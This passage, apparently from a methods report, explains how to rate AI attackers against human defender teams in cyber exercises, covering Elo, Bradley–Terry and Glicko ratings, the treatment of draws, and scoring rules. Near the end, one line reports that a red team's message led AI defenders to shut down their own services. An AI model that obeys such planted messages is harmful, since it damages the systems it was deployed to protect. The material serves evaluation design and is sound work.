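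But the calculation assumes that the matches are independent, and repeated runs against one team are not. If an attacker finds a badly configured server in its first run, it will probably find it again in the second. Six wins may then come from one weakness. Suppose the results of any two runs by the same attacker against the same team have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the attacker's win rate over n runs is then larger than it would be for independent matches by a factor of

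1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.2, ten runs give as much information as 3.6 independent matches. The standard error is 184 points instead of 110, and adding more runs never brings it below 155. For the two attackers with six runs each, the standard error rises from 201 to 284. No published exercise gives enough detail to estimate ρ for AI attackers against human teams, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

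Human teams also learn from each match, so they are stronger in later ones. More runs don't correct for this, because the model has only one strength parameter for each team. All the standard errors in this section are therefore best treated as lower limits.

Organisers who can choose should add teams before adding runs. Standoff 17 had 23 attacking and nine defending teams. If every attacker had played every defender once in even, independent matches, the standard error of the rating difference between two attackers would have been 164 points. Only gaps of more than about 320 points would have been clearly distinguishable from luck.

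### Linking one event to the next

Most organisers will want to compare this year's AI attackers with last year's. The two groups may never meet the same defenders, so the comparison needs a participant, such as an AI attacker kept unchanged, that takes part in both events.

Linking two events through a frozen attacker gives a less precise comparison than playing the same number of matches in one event. Suppose attacker A and the frozen attacker F each play six defenders in the first event, and F and a new attacker B each play six other defenders in the second. The resistance is 1.33 from A to F and 1.33 from F to B. These add in series to 2.67, so the standard error of the rating gap between A and B is 284 points. If A and B had each played the same 12 defenders in a single event, also using 24 matches, the standard error would have been 142 points.

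The standard error grows with the number of events in the chain. If F will be unavailable after the second event, organisers can run both F and a replacement, G, in that event and then use G as the link to a third. With six matches per attacker in each event, the estimated rating difference between an attacker from the first event and one from the third then has a standard error of 347 points. Organisers need to plan for this because they can only measure G against F while they have both.

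A company can withdraw or change a model it runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4 in 2023. Organisers can avoid this by choosing a model whose weights they can download and keep. They also need to save the exact tools, instructions and settings, since changing any of these could alter the attacker's strength.

A frozen attacker also becomes less useful as defenders improve. If F wins only 9% of its matches in the second event, each match provides about a third as much information as an even match, and the standard error of the rating difference between A and B rises from 284 points to 348. Organisers should replace a frozen attacker before it loses nearly every match.

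A frozen attacker's strength relative to other attackers may still change between events. Suppose F relies on stealing passwords, and the second event's network requires a physical security key to log in. F will do badly there for reasons that may not affect B. The same thing happens if teams study F's methods after the first event and prepare for them. If these changes lower F's strength by 150 points but don't affect other attackers, the fit will overrate B by 150 points relative to A. Playing more matches would make the estimate look more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

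Using two frozen attackers as links gives some protection, because organisers can check whether the gap between their ratings is the same in both events. With the same 24 matches, each event would have three attackers and four defenders, and the standard error between A and B would be 301 points, only slightly worse than with a single link. But the check is weak, because the standard error of the change in the gap would be 347 points, so organisers would only notice a shift of about 700 points. Choosing links that attack in different ways is still worthwhile, because one change to the network is then less likely to affect both.

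Human teams can also serve as links, but they change between events as members leave, train and learn. Glickman's rating systems allow for this by giving each player a rating deviation, which measures the uncertainty in the rating and grows while the player is inactive. *glicko boost*, a description of a later version, gives the original rule:

new deviation = √(old deviation² + c²)

Here c is the amount of change expected between events, and the deviation can't exceed 350 points. If a team's deviation is 110 points after ten matches and c is 100 points for a year, its deviation at an event a year later is 149 points. An analyst who uses a human team as a link should add this uncertainty to the comparison, but will have to guess c until the same teams have taken part in several events.

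## Should ratings be updated after each match or fitted all at once?

For a single exercise, analysts should fit all the results at once. Elo ratings updated after each match depend on the order of the matches and the choice of K, and they need dozens of matches per participant to settle. Updating after each match suits long-running competitions in which strengths change slowly.

### The same results in a different order

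Suppose an attacker and a defender both start at 1500 and play twice, with K = 32. If the attacker wins the first match, it rises to 1516 and the defender falls to 1484. The attacker is now the favourite, with an expected result of 0.546, so if it loses the second match it drops 17.5 points to 1498.5. If it loses first and then wins, it ends at 1501.5. A single fit to both matches gives the two sides equal ratings in either case.

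A three-point difference hardly matters, but the effect of match order grows with longer runs of wins or losses. Five wins followed by five losses leave the attacker at 1475 and the defender at 1525, and the reverse order swaps those ratings. The order alone changes the gap between them by 100 points. That might be reasonable if the attacker had become weaker halfway through, but if it is a frozen AI agent, its runs of wins and losses are probably due to luck.

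Elo also never revises the points awarded for an earlier result. Suppose attackers A and B both win their first match, A against team X and B against team Y, with everyone at 1500. Both attackers move to 1516. If X then beats every other attacker and Y loses to every other one, A's win was more impressive, but both wins are still worth 16 points. A full fit with a prior would rate A higher.

Organisers who want a live scoreboard can repeat the full fit after every match instead of using the Elo update. With a few dozen matches, each fit takes a computer a fraction of a second.

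### Choosing K

K determines how quickly a rating moves away from its starting value. In a fairly even match, each extra rating point raises the expected result by about 1/695. If an attacker's rating is too low, each match therefore closes, on average, K/695 of the remaining gap, or 4.6% when K is 32.

*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives a time constant of 695/K matches, which is how many matches a rating takes to close 63% of the gap to its true value. At K = 32, that is about 22 matches. As a rule of thumb, ratings settle after two or three time constants, or 43 to 65 matches at this K. They then still fluctuate around the true value, with a standard deviation of about √(174 × K/2) points.

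The table shows what this means for an attacker facing defenders whose ratings are already correct.

| K | Gap closed after 3 matches | Gap closed after 10 matches | Weight of the first of 10 results, compared with the last | Typical error once ratings settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 13% | 88% | 29 |
| 32 | 13% | 38% | 65% | 53 |
| 100 | 37% | 79% | 25% | 93 |
| 200 | 64% | 97% | 5% | 132 |

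No value of K works well for three to ten matches. With K = 10, two attackers whose true ratings differ by 400 points would be only about 50 points apart after ten matches each, because both would still be close to 1500. With K = 200, the ratings move far enough, but winning rather than losing the last match changes a rating by 200 points. A full fit with a normal prior of spread 1 would close about 43% of the gap after three matches and 71% after ten, and would give every match the same weight.

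Szczecinski examined six years of the FIFA men's football ranking, which uses an Elo update, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. Before ratings converge, the gaps between them are usually too small, so the formula makes matches look more even than they are.

A small K can put participants in the wrong order. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated three models in which A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never played C. With K = 1, B finished 20 points above A, even after averaging over 100 match orders. B had gained points directly from C, while A could gain them only through B and had not yet caught up. With K = 16, A finished slightly ahead of B, which is the correct order.

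### Drift between pools

Each Elo update moves points from the loser to the winner without changing the total. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) calls this property zero-sum. These updates can change a defender's rating even when the defender's skill hasn't changed.

Suppose a defender and a group of established attackers are evenly matched, all rated 1500. Ten weak new attackers then enter, also at 1500, and each plays the defender once and loses. With K = 32, the defender gains 16 points from the first win and 11 from the tenth. It ends at 1631, although it has not improved. The formula now gives an established attacker a 32% chance of beating the defender, but the true chance is still 50%.

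The newcomers were hundreds of points weaker than their starting rating. The update corrected only part of that error by lowering their ratings, and the rest wrongly raised the defender's rating. A maximum likelihood fit avoids this, because an attacker that has met only one opponent affects only its own rating. A prior that centres all the attackers on the same value brings back some of the error.

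The drift may well go the other way with AI attackers, since each year's new models are usually stronger than the previous year's. If ten strong newcomers entered at 1500 and each beat the defender, the defender's rating would fall to 1369, and readers might conclude that the human team was getting worse. Organisers who use Elo can reduce the problem by starting a new attacker at its predecessor's rating, or by using a larger K for newcomers than for established participants, as FIDE does.

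Ratings can also drift when the rules change. Suppose an exercise has two attackers and eight defenders, and a longer time limit is worth 200 points to the attackers. After enough matches, the gap between the pools will widen by 200 points. Since the sum of all ratings stays the same, each attacker will gain 160 points and each defender will lose 40. Most of the change would therefore look like an improvement in the AI attackers, because there are fewer of them.

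### Why Chatbot Arena changed its method

LMSYS chose Elo for its first chatbot leaderboard in May 2023 because it wanted a system that could handle many models, place a new model after relatively few votes and produce a single ranking. It soon found that the ratings varied considerably. It tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable but still let new models climb quickly, then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders, running the Elo update on each and combining the results.

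Shuffling made the ratings stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included variation from the update itself. When LMSYS switched to a Bradley–Terry fit that December, the average ratings and the ranking barely changed. The main improvement was that the intervals now reflected how many votes each model had. In a paper the following March, LMSYS also adopted standard errors that remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right.

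Shuffling the match order does not always produce stable rankings. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and reordered the results. When the better model won 60% of the time, its lead was stable. When the models were nearly equal, a single order could put the weaker one ahead. They recommend averaging over at least 100 orders. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tried up to 1,000 orders with K set to 3 and 5, and the ranks of some models were still unstable.

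Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *am-ELO*, using 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes by 42 people on 20 models, or about 23 votes per pair of models. The mean squared error of the predictions was 0.1238 for Elo averaged over 1,000 orders of the votes, 0.1234 for a single maximum likelihood fit, and 0.1208 for a fit that also estimated how reliable each voter was. The difference between the first two is much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.003, so the single fit predicted no better than the averaged Elo ratings.

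The two methods disagreed about some models of similar strength. Elo ranked koala-13b above vicuna-7b, and the single fit reversed their order. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Elo giving too much weight to koala-13b's many wins over weak models.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted some voters' answers, for example by reversing them. The fit that estimated voters' reliability had only 30% as many ranking inconsistencies as the other two methods. The single fit that didn't estimate reliability did no better than Elo here, so the improvement came from modelling the voters. An exercise might benefit similarly if several referees decide who won, but each referee would have to judge many matches. The researchers left out anyone with fewer than 50 votes.

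These comparisons used thousands of votes, so they make Elo look better than it would in a live exercise. Shuffling ten matches removes the effect of their order, but every shuffled run still starts at 1500 and stops after ten matches, so at K = 32 it would close only about 38% of the gap.

### The case for Elo when the model is wrong

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) makes the best case for Elo. They tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game renju and Chatbot Arena. They split each set in half and checked whether extra information from one half improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other. It did in all eight sets, which shouldn't happen if the model is correct.

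They then compared Elo with more flexible systems that can represent rock-paper-scissors patterns. One gives each player several numbers instead of one, and another estimates a separate win rate for every pair. The table shows the average prediction loss for five of the sets. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693.

| Results | Average games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Win rate for each pair |
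|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo beat the system with several numbers per player in five of the eight sets, even though its model was wrong in all of them. Tang, Wang and Jin explain this by splitting the loss into the part that arises because the model can't describe the truth and the part, called regret, that arises because the ratings must be learned as games are played. A more flexible system describes the truth better but has more regret. With few games per player, regret is the larger part, so the simpler system predicts better.

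They also prove an upper limit on Elo's regret that holds even if strengths change or the model is wrong, provided K shrinks over time. The average regret per match is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of participants and T is the number of matches. The constant is about 21 with the paper's values. For an exercise with nine participants and 20 matches, the limit is about 14, which is too high to be useful because giving each side a 50% chance in every match already achieves a log loss of 0.693. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for anyone running an exercise.

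The experiments support using a simple model when data are scarce. Scarce data in this study still meant dozens of games per player, so the argument should be stronger for an exercise with three to ten games each. But the experiments don't favour updating ratings after each match over fitting them all at once, because the more complicated models used for comparison were also updated match by match. The paper also measures regret against the best fixed ratings in hindsight, which are the ones a single fit would find.

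When the model is wrong, a bad schedule can produce misleading ratings under either method. Tang, Wang and Jin give an example with five players in which the second-strongest beats the third-strongest 60% of the time and does at least as well against everyone else. But the third-strongest plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games, while the second-strongest plays only the strongest and the fourth-strongest. Even with unlimited games, the third-strongest player ends up rated about 640 Elo points above the second-strongest. This is another reason to have all the attackers face the same defenders.

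### Teams that learn during the exercise

Human teams learn as they play, and so might an AI attacker that keeps notes from earlier matches. When strengths change, the order of the results can carry information, and shuffling the matches or fitting them all at once discards it. In the chess data, Tang, Wang and Jin found that Elo ratings computed in the true order differed clearly from those computed in 100 random orders.

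In an exercise, people learn much faster than Elo ratings adjust. If a team suddenly improves by 100 points, its next five matches will raise its rating by only about 21 points on average at K = 32, and the exercise may be over by then. A single fit to all the matches gives roughly the team's average strength during the event, which is usually good enough for comparing attackers if the schedule is fair.

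Suppose every team faces attacker A in the morning and attacker B in the afternoon, and the teams improve by 100 points in between. B's rating will come out about 100 points too low relative to A's, whichever method the analyst uses. The organiser can prevent this by having half the teams face B first. The analyst can then also estimate the learning itself by adding one term to the model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_i − d_j − g × t

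Here t is the number of matches the team has already played and g is the improvement per match. In this model, g is the same for every team. If every team met the attackers in the same order, the analyst couldn't separate g from the differences between attackers.

### Tracking uncertainty with Glicko

Glicko, which Glickman developed in the 1990s, avoids the choice of a single K by using each participant's rating deviation. The more uncertain a rating is, the further it moves after a match. After each even match against an opponent of known strength, the deviation changes according to

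1 / (new deviation)² = 1 / (old deviation)² + q² / 4

where q is ln 10/400, or 0.00576. The match then moves the rating as an Elo update would with K = q × (new deviation)².

A newcomer's rating moves quickly at first and then settles as its deviation falls. The deviation starts at 350. The first match lowers it to 247, with an effective K of 350, so a win in an even match raises the rating by 175 points. By the tenth match the deviation is 105 and the effective K is 63, so the same win adds 32 points.

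A match provides less information about the attacker when the defender's rating is uncertain. If every defender is also new, with a deviation of 350, each match provides only 45% as much information as one against a defender whose rating is known exactly. Ten matches then lower the attacker's deviation to 149 instead of 105.

Glicko usually processes all the matches in a rating period together, so their order within the period doesn't matter. But it uses the opponents' ratings from before the period. If a whole exercise is one period and everyone starts at 1500 with the same deviation, the ratings lose their main advantage over win rates, which is that they account for opponents' strength. Two attackers that each win three of five matches get the same rating, even if one faced much stronger teams.

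Glickman's later version, *glicko boost*, partly corrects this by running the update a second time with the opponents' new ratings. In its worked example, a player rated 2255 scores half a point in six games and falls to 2051 on the first pass. The second pass raises the rating to 2075, because some opponents had turned out to be stronger than their old ratings suggested.

The same version also responds to sudden improvement. If a player scores more than 1.96 standard deviations above expectation, the system increases the player's deviation and recalculates the rating. Another player in the example, rated 2075, scores 5.5 out of 6 and rises to 2330, compared with 2265 without this boost. This could suit a team that learns quickly, but a team that wins all three of its even matches is only 1.73 standard deviations above expectation, and would need at least four matches to qualify.

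*Glicko boost* and Glicko-2 need more data than one exercise provides. Glickman estimated the 12 settings of *glicko boost* from 132 months of chess results. Glicko-2 also tracks how erratic each player's results are. According to the documentation of glicko2.js, a JavaScript version of Glicko-2, Glickman recommends an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player in each rating period. Few participants in a live exercise will play that many.

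If the same human teams return year after year, analysts can combine the two approaches. Whole-history rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008, fits all results together but lets each player's strength change over time. In cyber exercises, each team could have a separate strength for each event, with a prior that makes large changes between events unlikely. A frozen AI attacker would keep one strength throughout, and each new version would enter as a new participant.

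## How should draws and partial successes be counted?

Organisers should decide before the event what counts as a win and record how far each attack got. Many intrusion matches end between clear success and clear failure, and how analysts count them can change which attacker ranks first. The choice of statistical model for draws usually matters less.

### What a draw could be

An intrusion match can end without a clear winner in at least three ways. Time may run out during the attack. The attacker may get in but fail to reach its objective because the defender contains it, for example by disconnecting the compromised machine from the network. Or the network may fail, so that neither side can continue.

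We learn little about either side from a network failure, so organisers should void the match and replay it if they can. They first need to find out who caused the failure, because if the attacker's own exploit crashed the server, voiding the match removes a mistake from the attacker's record.

Organisers can avoid draws in the other two cases by counting a match as a defender win unless the attacker reaches its objective in time. Every match then has a winner, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry model applies. But this rule can rank attackers differently from one that gives credit for partial success. Suppose two attackers each play ten matches against defenders whose strength we fix at zero. Attacker A reaches its objective in time in four matches, fails completely in five, and gets in but is too slow in one. Attacker B reaches its objective in time in three matches, fails completely in two,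 and gets in but is too slow in five.

| How the unfinished attacks count | A's rating | B's rating | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As defender wins | −70 | −147 | A |
| As half a win each | −35 | +35 | B |
| Not at all | −39 | +70 | B |
| As attacker wins | 0 | +241 | B |

The first rule suits an organiser who wants to know whether an attacker can do serious damage. It wastes information if attackers rarely reach the objective, because nearly every match then has the same result.

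### Half a win each

The simplest way to keep draws is to count each one as half a win and half a loss. The Elo update stays the same, with a draw scored as 0.5 instead of 1 or 0. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this a common heuristic in tests of language models but prefers a statistical model that gives draws their own probability. Butler and Whelan note that half-wins can work well if the goal is only to estimate strengths.

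Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out what the half-win rule assumes about draws. If P is the expected result from the Elo formula, the implied chances are P² for a win, 2P(1 − P) for a draw and (1 − P)² for a loss. These are the chances of winning both, one or neither of two independent rounds, each won with probability P. Equal opponents would draw half their matches, and a side rated 241 points higher, with an expected result of 0.8, would win 64%, draw 32% and lose 4%. An exercise with far fewer draws can still use half-wins to rank participants, but it shouldn't use these formulas to predict results.

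Counting draws as half-wins also makes the usual standard errors too large. After ten matches with an even score, standard software gives a standard error of 110 Elo points, regardless of how many matches were draws. If half were draws, the correct figure is about 78 points, because the attacker's score varies less by chance.

### Davidson's tie term

In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to give draws their own probability. If the attacker's strength is π_A and the defender's is π_D, the three chances are

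P(attacker wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_D + ν√(π_A π_D))

P(defender wins) = π_D / (π_A + π_D + ν√(π_A π_D))

P(draw) = ν√(π_A π_D) / (π_A + π_D + ν√(π_A π_D))

The number ν sets how common draws are. If it is zero, the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry.

Suppose π_A is 4, π_D is 1 and ν is 1. The square root of 4 × 1 is 2, so the chances of an attacker win, a draw and a defender win are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The attacker wins 57% of matches, draws 29% and loses 14%. Among matches with a winner, it wins four out of five, as it would without draws. If the two sides were equal, each result would have a one-in-three chance.

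The maximum likelihood fit of Davidson's model makes each participant's expected points equal its actual points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, and makes the expected number of draws equal the actual number. If all attackers play the same schedule, the fit therefore ranks them in the same order as the half-win method but spreads their ratings further apart. In the example above, A's rating would be −50 and B's +50, instead of −35 and +35. The standard errors grow in the same proportion, so Davidson's model is no better at telling the two attackers apart. The two methods put ratings on different scales, so mixing them on one list would be misleading.

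Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives an example of how much the scales can differ. A player with 48 wins and 24 losses against another has a strength ratio of 2, or 120 Elo points. A player with 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws has the same 48–24 score if draws count as half a win, but Davidson's model gives a ratio of 4, or 241 points. With only two players, the model estimates the gap from wins and losses alone, and the draws affect only the draw parameter ν.

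Edwards considers this undesirable, because many draws suggest that two players are close. The paper proposes estimating strengths from half-wins first, then estimating the draw rate. In a cyber exercise, the better choice depends on why the matches had no winner. If the attacker got in 32 times and the defender contained it each time, those matches are evidence of a close contest. If a faulty server ended those matches, the 32–8 record in the other matches is the better guide.

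### When draws keep ratings finite

Draws make infinite ratings less common, because a participant with even one draw cannot have won or lost every match. In the earlier exercise with 4 attackers, 5 defenders and one even match per pair, the chance that some defender wins or loses every match is 49% without draws and 12% if a third of matches are draws.

If a draw counts as half a win for each side, it counts in both directions when we check Ford's condition. An attacker with three wins and a draw against one defender scores 3.5 to 0.5, which gives a finite rating gap of 338 points.

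Davidson's model needs more data because it also has to estimate ν. From the same four matches, it estimates a 75% chance of a win, a 25% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss, which makes both the rating gap and ν infinite. Butler and Whelan extend their procedure to find cases like this, where one result has an estimated chance of zero and the other two remain possible. Results from other pairings can solve the problem. If they fixed ν at 1, the gap would be 526 points.

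### Rao and Kupper's threshold

An older model, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, treats a draw as a margin too small to decide the match. The margin is the difference in strength plus luck. The attacker wins if the margin is above a threshold η, the defender wins if it is below −η, and anything in between is a draw. With θ = exp(η), this gives

P(attacker wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_D)

P(defender wins) = π_D / (θπ_A + π_D)

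The remaining probability is the chance of a draw. This model suits matches with a time limit, because an attacker that is only slightly ahead may not finish before the match ends. The table compares the two models with ν = 1 and θ = 2, so that equal opponents draw a third of their matches in both.

| Attacker's lead in Elo points | Davidson: win, draw, loss | Rao–Kupper: win, draw, loss |
|---|---|---|
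| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 241 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 67%, 22%, 11% |
| 482 | 76%, 19%, 5% | 89%, 8%, 3% |

The models disagree most about how often strong attackers that fail to win will draw rather than lose. The number of draws per loss keeps growing as the attacker gets stronger under Davidson's model, but never exceeds θ² − 1, which is three in this case, under Rao and Kupper's. Davidson's model is the safer default for a ranking because Edwards notes that Rao and Kupper's can rank participants in a different order from their scores, even when everyone has played the same schedule.

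How draws are counted may not affect the ranking. *ORAV* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that generate video with sound, tried Davidson's model, Rao and Kupper's model, and counting each draw as half a win, along with different rules for which comparisons to include. The systems ranked in the same order under all 12 combinations. That test had up to 350 comparisons per pair, so the ranking from a small exercise could be less stable.

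Predicting how often particular opponents draw is harder. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues found that both models had errors of more than 10% for draws on Chatbot Arena, because a single draw setting could not fit every pair of chatbots. They cut the errors about a hundredfold by calculating a setting for each pair from a value for each chatbot. Human teams probably also differ in how often they draw, since a cautious team may contain many attacks without stopping any early. But an exercise with 20 matches has too few draws to estimate a separate setting for each team.

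### The order effect

Chess models often include both draws and an order effect, the advantage of playing White. When participants never switch sides, analysts can't separate the advantage of attacking from the attackers' strength, even with data on draws. In Davidson's model, adding a constant to every attacker's strength and subtracting it from every defender's changes the chances of a win, a draw and a loss exactly as an order-effect term would.

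### Do stronger opponents draw more often?

In chess, two strong players draw more often than two weak ones with the same rating gap, but Davidson's model gives both pairs the same chance of a draw. Glickman examined 19,453 games from international events between 1995 and 2007 in which the players' ratings were within 200 points of each other. Draws became more likely as the average rating rose, even after accounting for the gap. Strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans.

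Glickman's 2025 model therefore replaces ν with exp(β₀ + β₁s), where s is the average of the two players' strengths in log-odds. If β₁ is positive, stronger pairs draw more. In the US Chess Open data described earlier, the estimate of β₁ was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14. Letting the draw rate vary lowered a standard measure of misfit from 44,553 to 43,821. Analysts usually treat a difference of two or three on this measure as meaningful.

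The effect in those tournaments was modest. With no advantage for White, the fitted formula gives a 24% chance of a draw between two average players and 28% between two players about 350 points stronger. The paper gives 49% for the stronger pair, but that calculation omits their strength from the terms for a win and a loss.

The effect is much larger in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and can usually consult chess engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between the top players are draws, largely because of the engines. In the best-fitting model, the chance of a draw was 42% between two players rated 1500 and 95% between two rated 2500. The International Correspondence Chess Federation chose a version in which it rises only from 60% to 80%, partly because a draw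 barely changed top players' ratings under the best-fitting one. Frequent draws also make ratings less precise. Under Davidson's model, if equal opponents draw 95% of the time, 20 matches provide only as much information about the gap between them as one match that cannot end in a draw.

This pattern probably would not carry over to cyber matches. A chess game starts from a nearly balanced position, and good play on both sides tends to keep it balanced. A network either has or lacks a weakness that a strong attacker can exploit before the defender fixes it, so better play on both sides might produce more decisive results.

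The answer also depends on what counts as a draw. If a draw means that the defender contained a break-in, it requires an attacker that can get in and a defender that can respond, so draws may well become more common as both sides improve. If a draw means that time ran out, weak attackers will draw often because they never get in, and β₁ could even be negative. Organisers should therefore not borrow a value for β₁ from chess, and a single exercise provides too little data to estimate it.

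### Draws that come from the question

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's both assume that draws are most likely between equals. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether this is true of chatbots. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, about 160,000 comparisons in total, of which 30–40% were draws. They went through the comparisons in order, using the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, then updating the ratings after each one.

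Skipping the rating update after every draw improved predictions by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though draws were still among the outcomes to be predicted. For example, the accuracy of Elo ratings on one data set rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 of the comparisons for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had little effect, with draws only 4–11% less likely in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps. Easy questions produce draws because both chatbots answer them well, so these draws are weak evidence that the chatbots are equally good at harder questions.

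Networks can have the same effect in a cyber exercise. Every attacker gets in if the network has an obvious hole that no team can close in time, and every attacker fails if it has no weakness that anyone could find in four hours. These matches have a winner, but they are like draws between the attackers, since two attackers with the same result against the same defender are no easier to rank than before. Adding a network term to the model prevents an easy network from inflating an attacker's rating, but it can't recover the missing information. A few trial runs can identify such networks before the event.

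If unfinished matches are common on one network and rare on the others, the organiser should check that network for a cause before treating them as evidence of equal strength. Discarding all draws, as Tang and colleagues did for rating updates, is riskier with 12 matches than with 160,000. It would also discard real partial successes, such as B's five in the first example.

### When the success criterion decides who looks stronger

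Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) show in *Cybersecurity AI* how much the definition of success can matter. In 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box, two teams of AI agents each defended a machine while attacking the other team's identical copy. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. A team earned 100 points for a flag that required access to a user's account, 200 for one that required full control of the machine, and up to 200 for keeping its own services available.

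Twelve matches were draws. The most common result was 200–200, with both teams' services running and no flags captured. In one draw, a team captured a flag but also lost 100 points for service failures, so the score did not show its successful attack.

Availability decided 10 of the 11 wins. Balassone and colleagues attribute three wins to captured flags, but in two of those both teams captured the same flag and availability made the difference. A rating based on these wins would therefore mainly measure how well a team kept its own services running rather than how well it attacked.

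Team 2 won nine of the 11 contests that didn't end in a draw, although both teams used the same kind of agents. Counting each draw as half a win gives Team 2 a lead of 109 Elo points, while Davidson's model gives it a lead of 261. The Davidson estimate has a standard error of 136 points, so luck could explain the gap between the teams.

The researchers also directly compared attacking with defending. Attackers gained access in 13 of the 46 attacks (28%) across the 23 matches. Defenders patched at least one weakness in 25 of 46 cases (54%), a significantly higher rate. But they did so while keeping all their services fully available in only 11 cases (24%), and they also kept the attacker out in only seven (15%). Neither of these stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28%.

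The table treats each attack as a match and converts these counts into ratings.

| Rule for deciding the winner | Attacker wins | Defender wins | Defender's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker wins by gaining full control | 1 | 45 | +661 |
| Attacker wins by capturing the user flag | 6 | 40 | +330 |
| Attacker wins by gaining access | 13 | 33 | +162 |
| Defender wins by patching a weakness | 21 | 25 | +30 |
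| Defender wins by patching with services up | 35 | 11 | −201 |
| Defender wins by also keeping the attacker out | 39 | 7 | −298 |

In the fourth row, the attacker wins the 21 matches in which the defender patched nothing.

The same 46 attacks put the defenders 661 points ahead under one scoring rule and 298 points behind under another. The results differ so much because the attackers can fail to gain access without the defenders mounting a complete defence. Neither side succeeded in 26 of the attacks. If we count those as draws, Davidson's model puts the defenders 108 points behind.

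These results come from AI defenders, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents, so we can't infer from them how human teams would do. They are also only weak evidence of whether the machine determines the outcome. Of the four machines that appeared twice, one produced two draws, two produced a draw and a win, and one produced a win for each team.

### Stages of a breach

Organisers can avoid choosing a single rule by recording the furthest stage each attack reached. An ordered-outcome model then uses all the stages together. Tutz published a version of Bradley–Terry for ordered results in 1986, which Fang and colleagues list in their review. For a cyber exercise, we can write

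ln(P(reaches stage k) / P(stops before stage k)) = a_i − d_j − c_k

where c_k is the difficulty of reaching stage k, and later stages have higher values. With three outcomes and two thresholds an equal distance either side of zero, this is Rao and Kupper's model, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out.

For example, the agents behind Balassone and colleagues' counts were all alike, so we can set their strengths to zero. The thresholds are then 0.93 for access, 1.90 for the user flag and 3.81 for full control. Under the model, an attacker 200 Elo points stronger would gain access 55% of the time instead of 28%, capture the user flag 32% of the time instead of 13%, and gain full control 7% of the time instead of 2%.

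The next table shows how precisely we could estimate the strength of an attacker like those in the study from ten matches, if we already knew the thresholds and the defenders' strengths.

| What the organiser records | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Full control only | 377 |
| User flag only | 163 |
| Access only | 122 |
| All three stages | 120 |

Recording every stage is barely better than recording access alone, because access was the stage with the most even odds. But the organiser may not know in advance which stage will have the most even odds, and a wrong guess could triple the error. The thresholds have to be estimated from the results, so analysts should merge stages that attackers rarely reach. They should also count each attack as one result, because treating three stages as three separate wins would make the ratings look more precise than they are.

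The model assumes that extra strength multiplies the odds of reaching every stage by the same amount. An attacker that is good at getting in but poor at taking control would not fit. The stages also need a clear order, which is difficult when an attack does damage without gaining access. At the 2026 western regional, the red team's message led AI defenders to shut down their own services, which would count as a failed attack if organisers scored only access. They could add a stage for services that stay down for more than, say, 30 minutes, but they would have to decide in advance whether it ranks above or below a break-in.

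## Is one number per participant enough?

One rating per participant can fairly summarise who won most often, but it doesn't show what each participant is good at. Two defenders with the same rating may have opposite weaknesses, and then their ranking depends on which attackers and tasks the organiser chose. Small exercises rarely have enough matches to show whether this is happening.

### What the two-pool model assumes

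The two-pool model is what statisticians call additive, meaning that the gap between two attackers is the same against every defender, and the gap between two defenders is the same for every attacker. If one attacker's odds of winning are twice as high against team X as against team Y, every other attacker's odds must also be twice as high against X.

One number per participant is not enough when skills are specialised. Suppose attacker A is good at stealing passwords and attacker B at exploiting unpatched software, while team X guards its accounts badly and team Y is slow to patch. A beats X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, and B does the reverse. If every pair plays equally often, everyone wins half their matches. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives all four the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, when the attacker's actual chance is either 80% or 20%.

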